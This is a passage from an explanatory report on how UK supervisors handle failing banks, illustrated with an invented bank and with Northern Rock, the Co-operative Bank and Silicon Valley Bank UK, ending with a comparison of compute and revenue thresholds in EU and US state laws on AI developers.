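The PRA sets a timetable for the rescue, and Marlingford has to show that its plans are credible and will make a material difference. It proposes to sell hotel loans that it values at £400 million. If a buyer pays 95% of that value, Marlingford loses £20 million and its capital falls to £245 million. But its risk-weighted assets fall by £400 million to £2.1 billion, so its capital ratio rises from 10.6% to about 11.7%.

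The sale helps only if the price is high enough. Marlingford needs £210 million of capital to meet its 10% minimum after the sale, so it can afford to lose £55 million, or just under 14% of the value of the loans. If the buyer offers 80% of their value, the bank loses £80 million and its capital ratio falls to 8.8%. Supervisors could make matters worse by setting a deadline for the sale, especially if the buyer knows about it.

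In the version where Marlingford recovers, it gets 95% for the loans and also raises £80 million from new shareholders. Its capital rises to £325 million and its ratio to 15.5%, back above its buffers. Supervisors would still have reasons not to return it straight to stage 1, because they need time to see whether its new managers have fixed its lending controls.

While Marlingford looks for buyers and investors, the Bank of England and the FSCS confirm that they are ready for it to fail. The FSCS checks that Marlingford has removed the duplicate customer records. If this work began only at stage 4, the authorities would have three months at most to complete it.

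### Leaving while still solvent

A bank can also close before it fails. In a solvent exit, it transfers or repays all its deposits, including those above the FSCS limit, and gives up its permission to take deposits. The PRA counts a bank as solvent for this purpose if it is paying its debts as they fall due. The company may continue in another business afterwards.

Since October 2025, UK banks and building societies that are not systemically important have had to plan for a solvent exit even if they are healthy. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Solvent exit planning for non-systemic banks and building societies* (2024), a bank writes a solvent exit analysis and reviews it at least every three years. The analysis covers how the bank would close, what it would cost, who would decide and what might go wrong, such as key staff resigning, customers being impossible to trace or news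 of the closure starting a run. Once an exit becomes a reasonable prospect, or if the PRA asks, the bank writes a detailed plan for carrying it out.

*PS5/24* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority's response to the consultation, reports one objection that it was disproportionate to expect every firm to plan its exit, and a suggestion that only loss-making firms should prepare a full analysis. The PRA kept the rule for every firm but allows simple firms to write less. Its main argument was that a bank can remove obstacles, such as a tangled corporate structure, more easily before it needs to exit. This is a good argument, since a bank that waits until it is losing money will have to plan its exit while managing a crisis.

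Marlingford's best chance of a solvent exit was at stage 3. Suppose it could have sold its £4 billion of loans gradually at an average discount of 4%, losing £160 million, and spent another £60 million on redundancy pay, cancelled contracts and other closing costs. The total of £220 million would have left £90 million of its £310 million of capital for shareholders. At stage 4, a hurried sale at a 6% discount would lose £240 million. With the same closing costs, the exit would cost £300 million, but the bank has only £265 million of capital.

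Time is also short at stage 4. One respondent to the consultation said a bank could not in practice transfer its deposits in less than six months, and Marlingford expects to breach its minimum within three months. The PRA replied that a bank could repay its deposits instead, but Marlingford would have to sell its loans quickly to do that. If an exit no longer looks likely to succeed, the directors have to consider insolvency.

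A bank must choose indicators that warn it when an exit may be necessary, but they do not trigger one automatically. This leaves the decision largely to directors and shareholders, who have reasons to delay. At stage 3, Marlingford's shareholders could keep £90 million by closing the bank, or gamble on a recovery in tourism that might restore all their money. If the gamble fails, they lose the £90 million and others bear the remaining losses. The PRA can request an exit plan and limit the bank's deposit-taking, but supervisors would need to press for an exit early, while the directors can still plausibly argue that the bank will survive.

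### Stage 5: payout or transfer

In the version where Marlingford fails, the buyer offers only 80% for the hotel loans and investors refuse to buy shares. A newspaper reports that the bank is looking for money, and savers withdraw £300 million in a week. The PRA concludes that the bank is failing, and the Bank of England decides how to deal with it.

If the Bank keeps to its original plan, Marlingford enters insolvency and the FSCS begins its payout. A customer with £150,000 gets £120,000 from the FSCS and claims the other £30,000 from what is left of Marlingford.

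Suppose Marlingford owes depositors £4.2 billion, of which the FSCS protects £3.99 billion, and owes other creditors £100 million. The FSCS pays out the £3.99 billion and takes over the protected depositors' claims against the bank. As the law firm Clifford Chance explains, the FSCS ranks ahead of uninsured depositors and other creditors. If the liquidator eventually raises £4.1 billion from the bank's assets, the FSCS gets all its money back. Uninsured depositors and other creditors share the remaining £110 million, although the bank owes them £310 million. The FSCS therefore needs a great deal of cash at first but may eventually recover most or all of it.

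The Bank of England can instead transfer Marlingford to a buyer, as it did with Silicon Valley Bank UK in 2023, or to a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it owns. Customers keep access to their accounts, and those with more than £120,000 avoid losing the excess. But a buyer may refuse to take a bank with too little capital. Since July 2025, the Bank has been able to require the FSCS to make up the shortfall, under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS13/25* (2025) and the Act behind it. The UK government expected this money to be used mainly for small banks, according to its *Bank Resolution Recapitalisation Bill Cost Benefit Analysis*. The Bank cannot use this power for credit unions, because its powers to rescue failing banks do not cover them.

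If a careful valuation leaves Marlingford with £130 million of capital, the FSCS would have to provide about £230 million to bring its capital up to 14.5%. The FSCS recovers this money through a levy on banks and building societies, based on each firm's protected deposits and how risky the firm is. If the levy would exceed the annual limit, the FSCS can borrow from the Treasury and collect the money over later years.

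The PRA cites Treasury analysis that rescuing a bank in this way will usually cost less than insolvency. That may be true overall, but other banks could pay more. In this example, insolvency costs uninsured depositors and other creditors £200 million and the FSCS nothing in the end. A transfer protects the uninsured depositors, but other banks have to cover whatever part of the £230 million the sale of Marlingford does not recover. The Bank has to decide whether keeping the accounts open is worth that cost, and it is more likely to think so if many small companies need their deposits to pay staff at the end of the week.

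## How the judgements have gone wrong: Northern Rock, the Co-operative Bank and Silicon Valley Bank UK

Marlingford had to be invented because the PRA does not publish accounts of how it handles real banks. If supervisors spot a problem early and the bank fixes it, they keep quiet to avoid frightening depositors. Outsiders usually learn what supervisors did only after a bank has failed, or nearly failed, and Parliament or the Treasury has demanded an explanation.

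If supervisors moved 40 banks to stage 3 over ten years and 36 of them recovered, the public would see only the four failures and might conclude that supervisors always act too late. Publishing the other 36 cases would help, but some of those banks might have recovered anyway, so even the PRA could not be sure how many it had saved.

The missing cases also bias the lessons towards earlier intervention. After a failure, investigators ask whether supervisors should have acted sooner, but nobody orders an inquiry when supervisors wrongly push a sound bank into shrinking. The three cases below are good evidence of how British supervisors have misjudged banks, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

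### Northern Rock: an important bank with three supervisors

The FSA classed Northern Rock, the Newcastle mortgage bank, as a high-impact firm. Yet only three of the FSA's more than 2,000 staff worked on the bank permanently, though other teams visited regularly, according to Accountancy Age's *FSA bosses grilled over Northern Rock*.

Northern Rock's weakness was its funding, less than a quarter of which came from retail deposits by the end of 2006. The bank raised most of the rest in financial markets, partly through securitisation, which means selling investors bonds backed by mortgages. It had to keep finding investors to replace those whose loans fell due, and in August 2007 investors stopped lending. News that the Bank of England was providing emergency support then set off the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. The run lasted from Friday 14 to Monday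 17 September, when the government guaranteed the deposits. It nationalised the bank in February 2008.

Supervisors could have seen this dependence on markets from public information, and they had a good opportunity to discuss it in early 2006, when an FSA panel reviewed the bank. Instead, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008), the panel gave Northern Rock the lightest supervision available and lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three. The supervisors had given the panel no serious financial analysis, because the FSA's standard practice did not require any. The FSA's internal auditors later thought that such analysis might have drawn attention to the bank's ambitious growth targets, thin margins and reliance on wholesale markets. The CFO noted that one of the few issues the reviewers singled out for continuing attention was the finance director's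 coming retirement.

*The blame game* (Moore, 2008) reports that the auditors counted eight supervisory meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007. They also found that it was the only high-impact firm without a risk mitigation programme, the FSA's usual list of problems for a firm to fix.

In its published summary of the audit, the FSA admitted four failings. Supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about its business model as markets changed, and FSA managers had not checked the quality of the supervisors' work. The FSA had also assigned too few people to the bank and had not fully used the information it had. It placed its supervision of Northern Rock at the "extreme end of the spectrum" among the firms reviewed. Under a new supervisory enhancement programme, it promised a minimum number of staff for every high-impact firm, better training and more attention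 to liquidity.

The FSA's method of multiplying impact by probability may help explain why Northern Rock got so little attention despite its importance. Supervisors thought the bank was unlikely to fail, so they reviewed it less often and had less chance of discovering that they were wrong. The PRA's separate scales should make this mistake less likely, because a bank with high potential impact gets detailed analysis even at stage 1.

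Capital triggers would not have helped much with Northern Rock. In June 2007 the FSA allowed the bank to use its own risk models to calculate its capital requirement. This lowered the requirement, and the next month the bank announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. By the usual capital measures, it looked strong only weeks before it lost access to funding.

Better supervision might not have saved Northern Rock. The Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* (2008) put most of the blame on the directors' "reckless business model", but also found that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty". Even supervisors who had understood the danger in 2006 would have had few ways to deal with a failure. The National Audit Office found that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FSA had identified gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank in 2004,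 but had not made the work a priority. The committee called for a special procedure for failing banks, and Parliament created one in the Banking Act 2009. By then the FSA was already arranging another rescue without using the new procedure.

### The Co-operative Bank takes on a larger problem

Mark Zelmer's *Independent Review of the Prudential Supervision of The Co-operative Bank Plc* (2019) is an unusually detailed account of how British supervisors handled a single bank. The Treasury ordered it, using powers in the Financial Services Act 2012 for the first time. Zelmer, a former deputy superintendent at OSFI, the Canadian regulator, had access to internal records and spoke to 22 people. The PRA appointed him and lent him staff, which is a reason for some caution, but he criticised the FSA freely.

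The FSA treated the Co-operative Bank as one of its highest-impact firms, and in December 2012, when there were still five impact categories, the bank was in Category 1. However, the FSA considered it less important than the largest banking groups and gave it fewer supervisors. The PIF did not formally take effect until April 2013, and Zelmer instead traces the FSA's concern through its Watchlist of the most worrying firms. The bank was on the list from August 2009 to August 2010, and again from June 2012.

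The Co-operative Bank's troubles came from its merger with Britannia, then the second-largest building society. Britannia had lent heavily on commercial property and to riskier home buyers, and it depended on wholesale funding. In 2008 the FSA told it to hold £424 million of capital for risks that Britannia thought needed only £120 million. When the rating agency Fitch downgraded Britannia that November, the FSA expected withdrawals of wholesale deposits to become critical within about four months.

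The FSA considered other merger partners and concluded that only the Co-operative Bank was suitable, even though it was half Britannia's size. Zelmer remarked that a rescuer is usually larger than the firm it rescues. But the authorities had few alternatives. Building society savers then ranked behind wholesale creditors in an insolvency. The FSCS covered only £50,000 per person and had little experience of large payouts. The authorities also had no effective way of keeping a failed society's services running, and they feared that if Britannia collapsed, savers would withdraw money from other societies.

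They therefore did what they could to stop the Co-operative Bank from backing out. They encouraged the two firms to narrow a clause that would let the Co-operative Bank withdraw if Britannia's condition worsened. By July 2009 Britannia's capital had fallen to within £55 million of the level that would have triggered even the narrower clause. The FSA did not examine whether the Co-operative Bank had investigated Britannia's loans thoroughly. It also did not share its own stress test results for the merged bank, though it did not normally give buyers its confidential assessments of other firms.

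### What the stress tests showed

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a recession or another shock. The estimates below use the core tier 1 ratio, an older measure based on a bank's highest-quality capital. They exclude the effect of anything the bank's managers might do to limit the damage.

| Test of the merged bank | Scenario | Loan losses | Lowest core tier 1 ratio |
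|---|---|---|---|
| Co-operative Bank, December 2008 | Severe | £1.28 billion over 4 years | 5.3% |
| FSA, June 2009 | Consensus economic forecast | £1.55 billion over 5 years | 4.3% |
| FSA, June 2009 | Recession like that of the 1980s | £2.8 billion over 5 years | -0.5% |
| FSA, late 2009 (after the merger) | Recession like that of the 1980s | £2.8 billion over 5 years | -2.5% |
| FSA, 2012 | High interest rates | £2.2 billion over 5 years | 1.3% |

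The June 2009 test was fairly crude. The FSA's specialists were busy with other troubled banks, so ordinary supervisors did the work, using loss rates from similar lenders instead of detailed data on the bank's own loans. Even so, the result was close to the bank's actual loan losses from 2009 to mid-2013, which came to about £1.4 billion, slightly less than in the milder scenario. The tests largely missed about £600 million of other losses, which came from an abandoned IT system and from compensation, mainly for mis-sold payment protection insurance.

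The FSA made the test easier to pass. In January 2009 the authorities had decided that the merged bank's tier 1 ratio should stay above 7% under stress. By June the FSA was asking only for 4% on a slightly narrower measure, the core tier 1 ratio, in the milder scenario. The bank barely met this. Zelmer found no conclusive explanation for the change. A note to the Treasury and the Bank of England reported the result of the milder scenario but did not mention that the bank had failed the severe one by a wide margin.

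The pass also depended on generous accounting. The FSA gave the bank capital relief for changes to Britannia's risk models, although it doubted Britannia's risk management. It also counted gains on Britannia's assets and liabilities that would reverse in later years, a problem the Bank of England had pointed out.

Zelmer accepted that approving the merger may have been a reasonable way to buy time during a financial crisis. He also doubted that better stress tests would have changed the decision, because the FSA already knew the merged bank was weak. He was more critical of how supervisors used that time.

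### Three years of lesser problems

After the merger, the bank's supervisors had too much to do. Early in 2010 the team had five permanent members and no permanent manager, and it also supervised two insurers in the same group. Three more supervisors and a senior manager joined later that year. In May 2010 the FSA sent the bank a list of 12 actions, but the list did not specifically emphasise the bank's shortage of capital.

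The greatest danger in the loan book was refinancing risk. Suppose a developer has borrowed £8 million against an office block worth £10 million, and must repay the loan in 2013. If the block is worth only £7 million by then, no bank will lend £8 million against it, and the developer can't repay the loan, despite having paid the interest on time every month. The FSA's specialists rated this risk as high at Britannia in late 2009, but the figures that supervisors normally used to compare banks measured missed payments and existing losses. On those figures, the Co-operative Bank looked much like its rivals.

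The FSA asked for an outside review of the corporate loans, but chose an informal one because it thought a formal skilled person report would take too long. The bank and the accounting firm PwC agreed the terms between themselves. As a result, the review did not explicitly cover whether the loans were worth their recorded value or whether the bank had set aside enough for losses. PwC reported no significant concerns in 2010. That August, after the bank had also received more capital from its parent group, the FSA took it off the Watchlist. The FSA lowered several of the bank's risk scores the following month.

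A separate FSA review of the bank's capital in 2010 was also lenient. The FSA accepted that the bank could improve its position by £1.15 billion under stress through its own measures, and set the bank's extra capital buffer at £420 million. Zelmer doubted that the bank could have taken those measures in time, and noted that the buffer would have been much larger without them.

By August 2011 the FSA's strategy document listed the soundness of the bank's capital as a "longer term" priority. The immediate priority was combining the two businesses. Supervisors also had to deal with errors in the bank's liquidity reporting, a plan to restructure some of Britannia's debts and the sale of the group's life insurance business. Zelmer compared the supervisors to doctors treating a patient's chronic conditions before the acute one. Stronger lending controls could improve future loans, but the bank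 needed capital to absorb losses on loans it had already made.

Supervisors also missed a warning in the bank's accounts. In 2010 the bank began paying for its new IT system through a loan to a sister company, so it no longer had to deduct the spending from its capital. It told the FSA about the change, but Zelmer found no evidence that anyone there challenged it. When the bank cancelled the project in 2013, it had to deduct the spending all at once.

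From 2011 the bank was also trying to buy 632 branches from Lloyds, in a deal known as Project Verde. The FSA warned it several times, in writing and in person, that it might not be able to run a business of that size. Zelmer thought the FSA was right not to block the bid, because the terms became less risky and the bank seemed to be making progress. But the negotiations took up more of the supervisors' time.

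The FSA examined commercial property loans at 13 lenders in 2012. At the Co-operative Bank, the loans that borrowers probably could not refinance amounted to 134% of core capital, compared with an average of 70%. In December the FSA wrote to large banks about setting aside enough for bad loans. It did not expect the letter to make much difference, but the Co-operative Bank's annual charge for loan losses rose from £115 million to £469 million. In January 2013 the FSA raised the bank's capital requirement and buffer by a total of £1.32 billion. The bank withdrew from Project Verde in April and announced a capital shortfall of £1.5 billion in June. Its bondholders bore much of the loss, and the Co-operative Group lost control of the bank.

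Supervisors thus escalated about three years too late, despite having identified the main weakness themselves. They had also relaxed too early, taking the bank off the Watchlist partly because of a review that had not tested the value of its loans. A sensible safeguard would be to require direct evidence that the original problem is under control before moving a bank to a lower stage. American-style capital triggers would probably not have forced earlier action, because as late as December 2012 the FSA calculated that the bank had £340 million more than its required capital, not counting the buffer.

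### Zelmer's recommendations and the PRA's reply

Zelmer thought most of the problems he found had since been dealt with. PRA supervisors no longer have to handle misconduct as well as financial soundness, and other teams supervise insurers. They also have more specialists to call on. In 2017 the PRA began a programme to review the quality of major banks' assets on a three-year cycle, which addresses the gap in PwC's review. Zelmer still made eight recommendations, and the Bank of England's *The PRA and Bank's response to the Independent Review* (2019) answered each one.

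Zelmer noticed that the PRA's internal guidance covered procedure at length but included little on how to assess a bank's risks. The PRA agreed to write more guidance on mergers and other large transactions, which most supervisors rarely see. For risk assessment in general, it mainly cited its annual internal meetings about every firm. That answer is weaker now that the PRA has begun moving large firms to a two-year cycle.

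Zelmer also suggested more formal outside checks on the data that banks send to the PRA. In 2013 the PRA had rejected auditing this data because of the cost, but it agreed to reconsider. Skilled person reports later found weak controls, which suggests that Zelmer's concern was justified.

The PRA promised to look more closely at how banks account for IT spending, and to reconsider whether to limit how many assets banks can pledge to particular creditors. It also agreed to prepare supervisors better for upcoming rules and to watch for banks that get around existing ones. The PRA and the Bank of England promised to widen stress tests beyond loan losses, starting in 2019 with a pilot test on cyber attacks.

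The PRA was less receptive to Zelmer's concern about who loses when regulators protect the financial system. Britannia's savers had gained from the merger, but the Co-operative Bank's creditors had taken on more risk without knowing what the FSA knew. Zelmer suggested that the PRA consider how to balance financial stability against the interests of people in their position. The PRA replied that Parliament sets its objectives and that the Financial Conduct Authority protects consumers. This reply is legally correct but leaves open what supervisors should tell a bank that is about to rescue another.

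The PRA said in 2019 it would publish updates on its progress. In September 2023 it expected to include another update in its 2023/24 annual report, according to the Bank of England's *Independent Review of Co-operative Bank Supervision*. Progress is hard to measure because many of the PRA's 2019 commitments were to consider or re-examine something.

### Silicon Valley Bank UK: no critical functions, but a sale anyway

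Silicon Valley Bank UK was the British subsidiary of a Californian bank that served technology companies and their investors. In August 2022, under the PRA's policy on foreign banks with growing UK deposits, it changed from a branch into a separate company with its own capital and board. This helped when the parent failed, because the British authorities could sell the subsidiary without first having to separate its business from the parent's.

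On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank UK's parent announced a large loss on its bonds and a plan to raise capital. The parent's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and American regulators closed it on Friday. British customers withdrew about £3 billion from the UK subsidiary that day. That evening, the Bank of England said it intended to put the subsidiary into insolvency unless it received meaningful further information. It described the subsidiary as having a limited presence in the UK and no critical functions supporting the financial system.

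Technology companies warned ministers over the weekend that many of them could not survive without their deposits. Jeremy Hunt, the Chancellor, said on Sunday that the failure posed no systemic risk but seriously threatened some promising technology and life sciences companies. Early on Monday the Bank of England sold the subsidiary, which had about £6.7 billion of deposits and £5.5 billion of loans, to HSBC for £1. Customers kept access to all their money, and taxpayers paid nothing.

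The PRA does not appear to have published the subsidiary's impact category or PIF stage, but the subsidiary would probably have looked minor under the O-SII scoring method. If it had held 2% of all corporate deposits and made 2% of all corporate loans, with no other business, it would have scored 200 ÷ 6.5, or about 31 points, well below the threshold of 100.

On Friday the Bank of England was ready to let Silicon Valley Bank UK fail, but by Monday it was using special powers to sell it and keep it open. The Bank said the sale would keep banking services running, limit disruption to the technology sector and support confidence in the financial system. The sale might therefore seem to show that the PRA had misjudged the subsidiary's potential impact.

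But the Bank of England can use these powers without deciding that a bank is systemically important. Under the Banking Act 2009, it can sell a failing bank if this serves the public interest better than insolvency would. The public interest includes protecting depositors, keeping banking services going and maintaining public confidence. The Bank had no buyer on Friday, but by Monday it had one that could take over the deposits at no public cost. It could then reasonably prefer a sale even if insolvency would have done the financial system little harm.

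An impact category also measures harm to the financial system, but most of the danger here was to companies outside it. Suppose a start-up with 40 employees had £3 million in the bank. If the bank had become insolvent, the FSCS would quickly have paid the start-up £85,000, the limit at the time, but the start-up would have had to wait for the liquidator to recover some or all of the rest. It might have missed its next payroll even if it eventually got nearly everything back. If hundreds of companies in one industry had been in this position at once, the damage could have been serious without threatening another bank.

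The PRA may therefore have ranked the subsidiary correctly by its own definition. The clearer mistake was planning to put it into insolvency if it failed. Insolvency suits a bank whose customers are mostly households with balances below the FSCS limit, but this bank's customers were largely companies with far more on deposit. Supervisors could have seen this from the size of the deposits, but would have found it harder to predict how nervous markets would be that week. Credit Suisse had to be rescued the following weekend, and a failure that would have done little harm in a calm month might have done much more then.

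The case also showed that a bank can reach resolution too quickly for supervisors to work through the measures at each PIF stage. The subsidiary was profitable, but depositors ran because of its parent. A bank like this can go from ordinary supervision to resolution in three days.

### A new way to pay for a sale

HSBC could buy Silicon Valley Bank UK for £1 without asking for public money partly because the subsidiary still had plenty of capital. A buyer might refuse a small bank that had lost most of its capital on bad loans. Large banks must issue debt that the Bank of England can turn into new capital if they fail, but small banks generally don't have to. Before 2025, if a small bank had no buyer, the Bank of England might have had to choose between putting it into insolvency and asking the Treasury for money.

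The Bank Resolution (Recapitalisation) Act 2025, which became law that May, added a third option, the FSCS funding that could have made Marlingford fit for sale. The Bank can therefore wait until a bank fails before deciding whether its customers need uninterrupted service, so a mistaken impact category does less harm.

The Act may also make companies less careful with their deposits. A finance director who has seen the authorities protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank UK may not bother to spread the company's money among several banks. Owners have less reason to relax than depositors, because they can still expect to lose their investment if their bank fails. The Bank of England has not promised to use the Act for every small bank, so large depositors would be unwise to count on it.

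The new arrangement is better suited to one failure than to several. Marlingford needed about £230 million. Ten similar lenders would need about £2.3 billion, and the FSCS would eventually have to collect it from surviving banks that might be short of capital themselves. The authorities would also need to find ten buyers.

### When small banks fail together

In July 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International because of widespread fraud. Local authorities and other large depositors became wary of small banks and withdrew money from them, while a recession and falling property prices damaged the banks' loans. Within three years, about a quarter of some 65 small British banks had in some sense failed. The Bank of England lent to a few of them because it feared the trouble would spread to larger banks.

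Building societies had a similar experience after 2007. Zelmer lists seven that became part of larger societies between June 2008 and February 2010, in one case after the authorities had split up the business. Nationwide took on all or part of three of them. When Britannia needed a partner, the FSA ruled out Nationwide because it was still absorbing earlier acquisitions. Each rescue was manageable on its own, but together they left the obvious rescuer unavailable, and a much smaller bank had to take on Britannia.

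Rating banks one at a time can hide the danger of several failing together. Suppose there are 20 small banks, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are unrelated, the chance of five or more failing in the same year is less than one in 700,000. Now suppose they all lend to the same kind of property developer and fail only in a property slump, which comes in one year out of 50 and gives each bank a 50% chance of failing. Each bank's overall chance of failure is still 1% a year, so its PIF stage could be the same, but the chance of five or more failing together is now about one in 50.

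Zelmer thought that small institutions might become more likely to fail together. Depositors can move money in minutes, and Open Banking, introduced in 2018, lets customers give outside companies access to their bank data and use them to help manage their money. Such a company might move customers' savings at the first sign of trouble, to avoid having to explain why it had left them in a failing bank. Even if the savings were insured, the company might still move them to protect its own reputation.

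Zelmer's main example was Home Trust, a medium-sized Canadian lender that relied on investment firms and other intermediaries for most of its deposits. Canadian securities regulators penalised it in 2017 for not disclosing evidence of mortgage fraud. Intermediaries became reluctant to leave money there, and depositors ran, even though most had little to lose because their deposits were insured. An American investor had to rescue it. The case shows how such a run can happen, but Home Trust had an unusual funding model, and the run did not bring down a group of similar lenders. His wider prediction was therefore more speculative than his findings about the Co-operative Bank.

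The run on Silicon Valley Bank UK fits his concern about speed, although most deposits there were uninsured, so customers had good reason to hurry. Small British banks with many large business deposits are probably more exposed to such a run than those with mostly insured household savings.

In its definition of Category 4, the PRA acknowledges that trouble across a whole sector can cause disruption, but a bank's category still describes only that bank. Supervisors could also rate groups of banks that share a funding source or type of borrower, and prepare for several to fail in the same month. The rating would depend on the group's combined deposits, how likely its members would be to lose money together and how many buyers would be left. A group of Category 4 banks might then justify as much work as a single Category 2 bank.

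## Deciding which AI developers get the closest oversight

The PRA starts by assessing how much harm a bank could do, and lawmakers have to make a similar assessment when they decide which AI developers to oversee most closely. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on numerical thresholds. All four set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, and the three states also set one for the developer's revenue. These thresholds are a rough attempt to measure potential impact, using computation as a proxy for what a model can do and revenue as a proxy for the developer's size.

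Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and the states' threshold is 10^26. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the EU's threshold in about 29 days and the states' in about 290.

According to Caputo (2025), regulators had good reasons to base the threshold on training compute. Governments can track the resources that large training runs need, and the amount of computation roughly predicts the resulting model's capabilities. A compute threshold also keeps the burden on big companies, which can best bear it.

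### The tests and the duties

The table gives each law's test for its strictest tier and the main duties that follow.

| Law | Test for the strictest tier | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes above 10^25 training operations, or a model that the European Commission designates on other grounds | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents | In force |
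| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations, and revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
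| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, but with a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit | Mostly takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit following in 2028 |

The EU's duties began to apply in August 2025, and companies had until August 2026 to comply, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). The 10^25 figure is unchanged by the EU's recent amendments to the Act, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

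The states also have a lighter tier for companies that meet the compute test but not the revenue test. These companies must publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. The revenue test includes affiliates, so a developer can't avoid it by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

All three states define the harm they want to prevent in the same way, and the definition does not depend on the developer's revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian law, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful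 human oversight, or evaded control.

New York's test originally covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes. In March 2026 the state replaced this spending test with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group facing the strictest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

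The state laws could still lose their force. Koonin (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that sought to override state AI regulation and a March 2026 White House framework that urged Congress to set one national standard. To set one, Congress would have to choose its own test. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of these laws, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often obstructed legislation.

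### How the laws compare with the PRA's procedure

The PRA calculates a score for each bank, has supervisors review it, repeats the exercise every year and tells the bank its category. None of the AI laws includes all four steps.

| PRA's step | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate a score | One threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Two thresholds |
| Have experts review it | Yes, in some cases | No | No | No |
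| Revise it every year | No, only "when necessary" | Yearly advice on the definitions, due from January 2027 | Yearly report from 2028, with any recommended changes to the law | Yearly report from 2029, with any recommended changes to the law |
| Tell the firm | The developer notifies the Commission, which publishes a list of models | No | The developer files a statement, and the state publishes a list of developers | Same as New York |

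A compute threshold is cruder than the PRA's score because it only separates developers above it from those below it, whereas the PRA sorts firms into four impact categories. A company at 1.1 times the threshold is treated the same as one at 50 times.

The EU comes closest to the PRA's expert review. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. The criteria in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the model's size and the quality or size of its training data. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer has to send these arguments with its notification, which is due within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the developer learning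 that it will. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

No official in the three states has a similar power to move a developer to closer or lighter oversight. New York gave the work to an office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules to implement the law and consider extra reporting requirements, but the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* does not explicitly let it change the thresholds.

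The PRA reconsiders each bank's category every year, while California's Department of Technology will reconsider the law's definitions every year. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and legislators must then decide whether to adopt them. The EU has no yearly deadline for reviewing its compute threshold. The European Commission (2025) explains that the yearly review it must carry out covers the list of high-risk uses of AI, a separate part of the Act.

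### Two invented developers

Larkfield and Pinmill are invented companies. Larkfield has $6 billion of annual revenue. It trained its main model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and 150 million people use it. Pinmill has 50 employees and $30 million of revenue. It spent $12 million on computation and trained its model with 8 × 10^24 operations. In a test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, Larkfield's model completes 80% of the tasks and Pinmill's completes 75%.

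| Test | Larkfield | Pinmill |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Above | Below |
| EU capability test or designation | Covered | Possibly covered, if someone evaluates the model |
| State compute threshold | Above | Below |
| State revenue threshold | Above | Below |
| Result in the three states | Strictest duties | No duties |

Only the EU has a way to bring Pinmill under closer oversight. The first test under its law is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that it does. If an evaluation showed that Pinmill's model had such capabilities, the company would have to notify the Commission. But Pinmill has little reason to pay for an evaluation that could bring it more regulation, so the Commission might have to find the model on its own.

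Copying the PRA's scoring method would not solve this problem. A bank does harm mostly when people lose access to its services or when it cannot pay what it owes, so its market share is a reasonable guide to its importance. If Pinmill had 0.2% of the market for AI models, a market-share score would put it near the bottom, yet a single criminal using its model could do almost as much damage as one using Larkfield's.

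An AI regulator would therefore need to measure potential impact in two ways, by how much people depend on a model and by how dangerous its abilities are. Suppose it gave Larkfield 90 out of 100 for dependence and 80 for dangerous abilities, and gave Pinmill 1 and 75. Averaging the scores would give Larkfield 85 and Pinmill 38, which would hide the danger Pinmill poses. Using each developer's higher score would give them 90 and 75. The regulator could then treat both as important while asking Larkfield to do more to keep its service running.

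The way regulators count computation could also change Pinmill's position. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger "teacher" model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the teacher's computation as well. If Pinmill had distilled Larkfield's model, this method would put Pinmill far above both compute thresholds, but its low revenue would still keep it out of the states' strictest tier.

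New York's original law covered some distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. Pinmill's model might have qualified, but the company had spent too little to count as a large developer.

### Why fixed numbers age

A fixed computation threshold can become outdated because better training methods may let developers produce the same abilities with less computation. The EU's law lists such improvements as a reason for the European Commission to update its threshold.

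Suppose the computation needed for a given ability fell 13-fold a year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about 11 months, and a company could match Larkfield's model with Pinmill's computation in about 17 months. If the computation needed fell only threefold a year, the first change would take about two years and the second about three. Either way, a fixed threshold could miss a dangerous ability soon after legislators had agreed on it.

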